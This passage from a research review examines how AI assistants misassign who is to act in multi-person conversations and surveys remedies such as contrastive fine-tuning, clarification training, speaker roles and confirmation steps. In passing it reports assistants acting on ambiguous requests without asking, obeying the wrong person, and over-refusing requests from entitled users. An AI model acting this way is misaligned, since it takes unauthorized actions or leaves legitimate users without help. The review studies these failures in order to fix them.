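| Misread grammar | Names the wrong person when asked | Training on balanced pairs of sentences | Almost none for control |
| Unnoticed ambiguity | Acts on an open request without asking | Training to ask | Several studies, none about who should act |
| Lost speaker identity | Correct only when someone fixes the speaker labels | Training on identical words from different speakers; separate message roles | One study of voice assistants; roles untested |
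| No rule about who is bound | Knows who said what but obeys the wrong person | A written policy and a ledger | Tested on cancelled promises |

The policy and the ledger have the most direct support, since Wei and colleagues tested them on agents that owed somebody an action.

### Training on balanced pairs

After GPT-2 failed their test of "promised", Lee and Schuster suggested adding similar sentences to the training data. They didn't try this, and warned that it might solve the problem only for those constructions. They suspected that a model needs some access to meaning, beyond the text itself, to learn how "promise" differs from "persuade".

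The usual way to add such sentences is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. One example might give the sentence "Bob told Carol to order the chairs" and ask who is to order them. A paired example would change only "told" to "promised". The set needs equal numbers of both kinds. If it had the 50-to-1 ratio that Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found in web text, training would do little to weaken the nearest-noun rule.

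A model could also get every example right by memorizing which name goes with each verb, the first for "promised" and the second for "told". To detect this, researchers can keep some verbs out of training and test the model on them. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "lexical generalization" for the ability to use a familiar construction with new words. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests this ability on subject-verb agreement, with 13 new nouns in one condition and 36 new pairs of verb forms, such as "runs" and "run", in another.

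English has too few verbs like "promise" to do this well for control. Many speakers dislike even "promised Carol to order", and "guaranteed Carol to order" is worse. An invented verb might work better. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) fine-tuned models on sentences with the made-up verb "blorked", then tested them on other forms of those sentences, including passives.

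A similar test for control could define a new verb before using it. Suppose the model reads that to "drell" someone to do something is to give them your word that you will do it. In "Bob drelled Carol to order the chairs", Bob is then supposed to order them. If the definition instead says that to drell someone is to give them an instruction, Carol is. A model relying on a list of verbs couldn't get both answers right, because the verb is new and the sentence is the same in both cases.

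A model could still pass by always choosing the first name after a verb of commitment. The test should therefore include "Bob drelled Carol to be allowed to leave early", where Carol gets to leave under the first definition. A model that gets all of these right only after training has probably learned something close to control.

This is a proposal, and nobody seems to have published such a study. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds came closest when they trained a Dutch model on one example of each sentence pattern, but they tested it on the same patterns. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme avoided training because they wanted to find out what models had picked up from ordinary text. They were also concerned that training might simply teach a very large model to answer control questions.

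Fine-tuning can also fail. In *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well* (2020), fine-tuning an older kind of network on artificial sentences did not reduce its agreement errors on simple ones. Either the network forgot earlier learning or it had never learned the rule. Mixing ordinary text into the training set should reduce the risk of forgetting.

The pairs may address the wrong problem for larger models. The 14B model that Lu and colleagues tested chose the right paraphrase for only 58% of subject-control items, but did better when answering questions. It might gain more from examples in many formats, including some that end in an action, such as sending Bob a reminder, instead of a name. Adding hints to the prompt is easier but unreliable, since questions about who told whom raised GPT-3's score on some control sentences and cut it to zero on passive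 ones.

### How models learn to ask

Suppose an assistant can't tell whether Alice wants it or Bob to close a ticket. If its trainers score each reply on its own, a guess earns credit about half the time, while a question earns none because it doesn't close the ticket. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary training on human ratings also favors guessing over asking. Raters see one reply at a time, and they may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a question that leads to a better answer.

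Zhang and colleagues began with supervised examples. They gave GPT-4 factual queries that each had several acceptable answers, and it wrote a clarifying question for each query and the reply that would point to each answer. Smaller models then learned to imitate these questions.

The model then went through preference training, in which it learned from comparisons between candidate replies. The candidates for each query were six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Simulated users, each wanting a different answer, replied to the questions, and the model then gave its final answers. A candidate's score was the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tied, the direct answer won, which discouraged needless questions.

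The same scoring could work for "Close the ticket". If two of four simulated Alices want the assistant to close it and two want Bob to, closing it immediately satisfies two of them and asking satisfies all four, so the model learns to ask. If all four want the assistant to close it, closing it and asking satisfy the same number, and the model learns to close it.

Models that always asked gave better answers when trained this way than when a standard reward model, which rates single replies, had ranked their questions. The gain was about 4 to 6 points out of 100 for three base models. Results were weaker for deciding when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% of the time, but its choices matched human labels of which queries were ambiguous in only 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices. Zhang and colleagues point out that the human labels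 don't account for the model avoiding questions whose answers it couldn't have used. Still, a model that barely distinguishes ambiguous requests from clear ones isn't much help in deciding whether an assistant should ask before it orders twelve chairs.

Other methods take more of the later conversation into account. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) estimated the value of each reply by simulating the next few turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reward combined success at the task with a judge's rating of the conversation, minus a penalty for length. They used this reward to choose examples for supervised training, to train on preferences, and to do reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and training strengthens those that earn more reward.

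Llama 3.1 8B solved 11.0% of hard math problems without this training, 12.5% with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions, and 16.5% with the best version of the training. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Interactivity scores rose much more, from 46 to 92 on one task, but a language model gave those scores, and a similar rating was part of the training reward.

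### Rewarding when to ask and what to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking a useful question. To measure how useful a question was, they had a frozen copy of the model estimate the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(right answer | with the reply) − log P(right answer | without it)

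If the reply raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.75, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The reward for timing is 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and −0.3 for failing to ask. For a clear query, it is −0.3 for asking and 0 for answering directly.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables. Of these questions, 16% were ambiguous. The answer score measures word overlap with the right answer, and a perfect score is 1.

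| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that lets it ask or answer | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Supervised examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The model trained only on supervised conversations never asked a clarifying question, even though those conversations contained them. Prompting made it ask more often about clear queries than ambiguous ones. Reinforcement learning did much better, although the model still asked for clarification on 26% of clear queries, which is a high rate. Because most of the queries were clear, about 61% of its questions were unnecessary. At the same rates in an office where 5% of requests are ambiguous, about 85% of its questions would be unnecessary.

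The sizes of the bonuses determine how readily such a model asks. If q is the probability that a query is ambiguous, asking earns 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) on average, and not asking earns −0.3q. Under the timing reward, asking therefore earns more whenever q is above one third, whether the mistake would be a misread table or a roomful of unwanted chairs. For obligations, trainers could instead penalize the model for each minute people lose to a wrong action or a question, which would teach it to ask when a question would take less time than a wrong action would be expected to waste. This method is untested, and someone would have to estimate the lost time for every training task.

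All three studies taught models to ask what a user wanted. This training may also lead models to ask who should act, but none of the studies tested that.

### Simulated users who speak too clearly

Training on thousands of conversations with real people would be slow and expensive, so language models usually play the users. These simulated users tend to be more cooperative and better organized than real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results.

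People preferred the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, so the training made no detectable difference. When the simulator was instead a model fine-tuned on messages real users had written to chatbots, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. In automated tests, giving the role-playing model different personalities helped somewhat, but using a larger one didn't. Training with a role-playing simulator can work, since Wu and colleagues found that it benefited real people. Their result may have differed because their writing task was narrower than the open-ended chats in this study.

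People also leave things out, or a bad connection cuts them off. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by replacing random sentences in a simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]". An agent based on Qwen3.5-4B and trained with clear users completed 85.5% of booking tasks, but only 74.6% when about 40% of the sentences were missing. Training it with the same gaps raised this only to 74.8%.

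Asking more questions didn't solve the problem either. Warning agents in the prompt that replies might be incomplete made them ask questions roughly five times as often after a sentence was lost, but changed their success by less than two points. They often failed to recognize what was missing, and marked as missing about half of the details they had already received.

The agent improved more when it wrote down, before each action, what the task needed, what was missing and how it was trying to fill the gap. Standard reinforcement learning gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. Bao and colleagues used the notes to find turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation, and gave more credit to those that led to success. With the same losses, the 4B agent's success rate rose from 74.8% to 81.5%, and a 2B agent's from 72.0% to 76.8%.

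These gains are promising but uncertain. Three runs of one set-up differed by up to 6.1 points, more than the smaller agent gained. The new method also started from a short round of supervised training that the standard one didn't have. Another proposal is to adapt the method to obligations by having the agent note who is to act, who is bound and to whom, and leave a blank for anything the messages don't settle.

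Trainers can also make simulated requests vague on purpose. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which an agent trained on precise requests rewritten as underspecified ones learns to ask only when necessary. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also varies how many exchanges the assistant may use, and tests the result with people. To train an assistant on obligations, trainers could delete "Bob" from "Bob, please order the chairs". They would still know whom the simulated speaker meant, so they could check whether the assistant found out by asking.

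### The same words in two voices

When someone asks a voice assistant, "Should we order the new pasta?" and a second person cuts in with "No, let's just get the usual," many voice models treat the exchange as one person changing their mind. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 88,000 training items built to correct this error.

Researchers took requests from an existing dataset for voice assistants, had a language model write 26 kinds of interruptions by a second person, and turned the text into synthetic speech with two voices. If the second person corrects a mistake or offers a useful suggestion, the assistant should take it into account while still answering the first person. If the remark is irrelevant, the assistant should ignore it.

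Lee and colleagues added an important set of counterexamples. They picked transcripts that one person could plausibly have said and recorded them again in a single voice. Because the words were identical, the model could get both versions right only by detecting from the audio whether the speaker changed.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The first column of figures shows how often the model followed the intended strategy when a second person interrupted. The second shows how often it wrongly reacted as if someone had interrupted when only one person had spoken.

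| Training | Handled a real interruption correctly | Imagined an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 12% |
| Interruptions only | 82% | 86% |
| Interruptions and ordinary requests | 82% | 67% |
| Counterexamples added | 83% | 16% |

Without the counterexamples, the model had mostly learned which words sound like an interruption. A test containing only real interruptions would not have revealed this, because all three trained versions did about equally well on them. Training on interruptions alone also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 61 to 51, and adding ordinary requests brought it back to 59.

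Training raised correct handling from 17% to 60% on 100 real recordings from meetings, a sitcom and the researchers' own sessions. Telling the untrained model that several people were present, and whether to use or ignore the second speaker, raised its score on the synthetic interruptions only from 24% to 37%. People preferred the trained model's responses in 60.5% of comparisons and the untrained model's in 28.0%.

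The study measured how models responded, so it doesn't show whether they would assign a promise to the right speaker. The same design could test that in text. Bob would send "I'll order the chairs" in one version and Carol would send it in another, with everything else unchanged, so the right person to remind would change with the sender. In a third version, Bob could type "Carol: I'll order the chairs" in his own message, which doesn't bind Carol. No one appears to have trained a model on examples like these.

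### A separate role for each person

Text systems could also give each person a separate role, as in a format Yang and colleagues describe, instead of putting everyone's messages into a single user's turn. The software would mark Alice's and Bob's turns differently, just as it now marks the user's and the assistant's. If users couldn't type those marks themselves, Alice could no longer pass off a line as Bob's.

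Yang and colleagues couldn't test this format, so there is no evidence yet that it would help. Developers would need to train models on the format, including with groups of different sizes. Even with separate roles, a model would still have to work out whose instruction counts. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 86% of instructions correctly when users agreed but only 62% when they conflicted, even though every message had a name on it.

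Stricter training on who may ask for what can make a model refuse too many legitimate requests. In the test of confidential information, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting it but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to it. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9, so a model can be careful without refusing so many legitimate requests. An assistant trained to avoid other people's tasks also needs to be tested on whether it does its own, because it could avoid other people's tasks by doing nothing at all.

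Echoing has a simpler partial remedy, which is to make agents state their role in every message.

### Confirming who will do what

Developers can add a confirmation step before consequential actions even with current models. A useful confirmation would name who must act, what they must do and whom they owe it to. The studies described here didn't test this proposal.

Suppose Alice writes "Please order the chairs" in the channel she shares with Bob, Carol and the assistant. The assistant could reply:

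> Alice, should I order the 12 chairs for you, or will Bob or Carol do it? The chairs can't be returned, so I won't order anything until you answer.

If Alice chooses the assistant, it could post, "I'm ordering 12 chairs for Alice. Bob and Carol, you don't need to order any." This second message matters because Bob may already be preparing to order the chairs himself.

"Shall I go ahead?" would be shorter but much less useful, because Bob might answer "yes" thinking the assistant means the reminder he wanted. Naming the parties also helps catch errors that don't come from ambiguity. If the assistant has misread "Bob promised the assistant to order the chairs", the message "I'm about to order 12 chairs because Bob asked me to" gives Bob a chance to object.

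Asking people to confirm every action would be tiresome. In the invented results for the chairs test, the model placed 276 orders. Confirmation could have prevented 126 of them, which were either mistakes about someone else's task or guesses about an open request. The other 150 were clearly the model's own tasks, so asking for confirmation would have interrupted someone for no reason. People who see too many confirmations will probably start approving them without reading. It makes sense to reserve confirmations for actions that are hard to undo, and to send a notice instead when the team can still cancel the order.

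A confirmation before acting also can't catch a task that the assistant wrongly leaves to someone else, which happened 30 times in the same results. The assistant could handle these cases by telling Alice, "I'm leaving the chairs to Bob, who said he'd order them." If that is wrong, she can correct it while there is still time to order them.

Software can enforce part of this. The ordering tool could be set to run only if the assistant fills in who is to act, for whom, and which message authorized the action. The software would then look up that message in its own record and check who sent it. This might have stopped the agent that published Gareth Dwyer's typos, if the record came directly from what he typed and the agent couldn't write to it. The check doesn't show whether the assistant understood the message, so Alice should still see the names before anyone buys twelve chairs.
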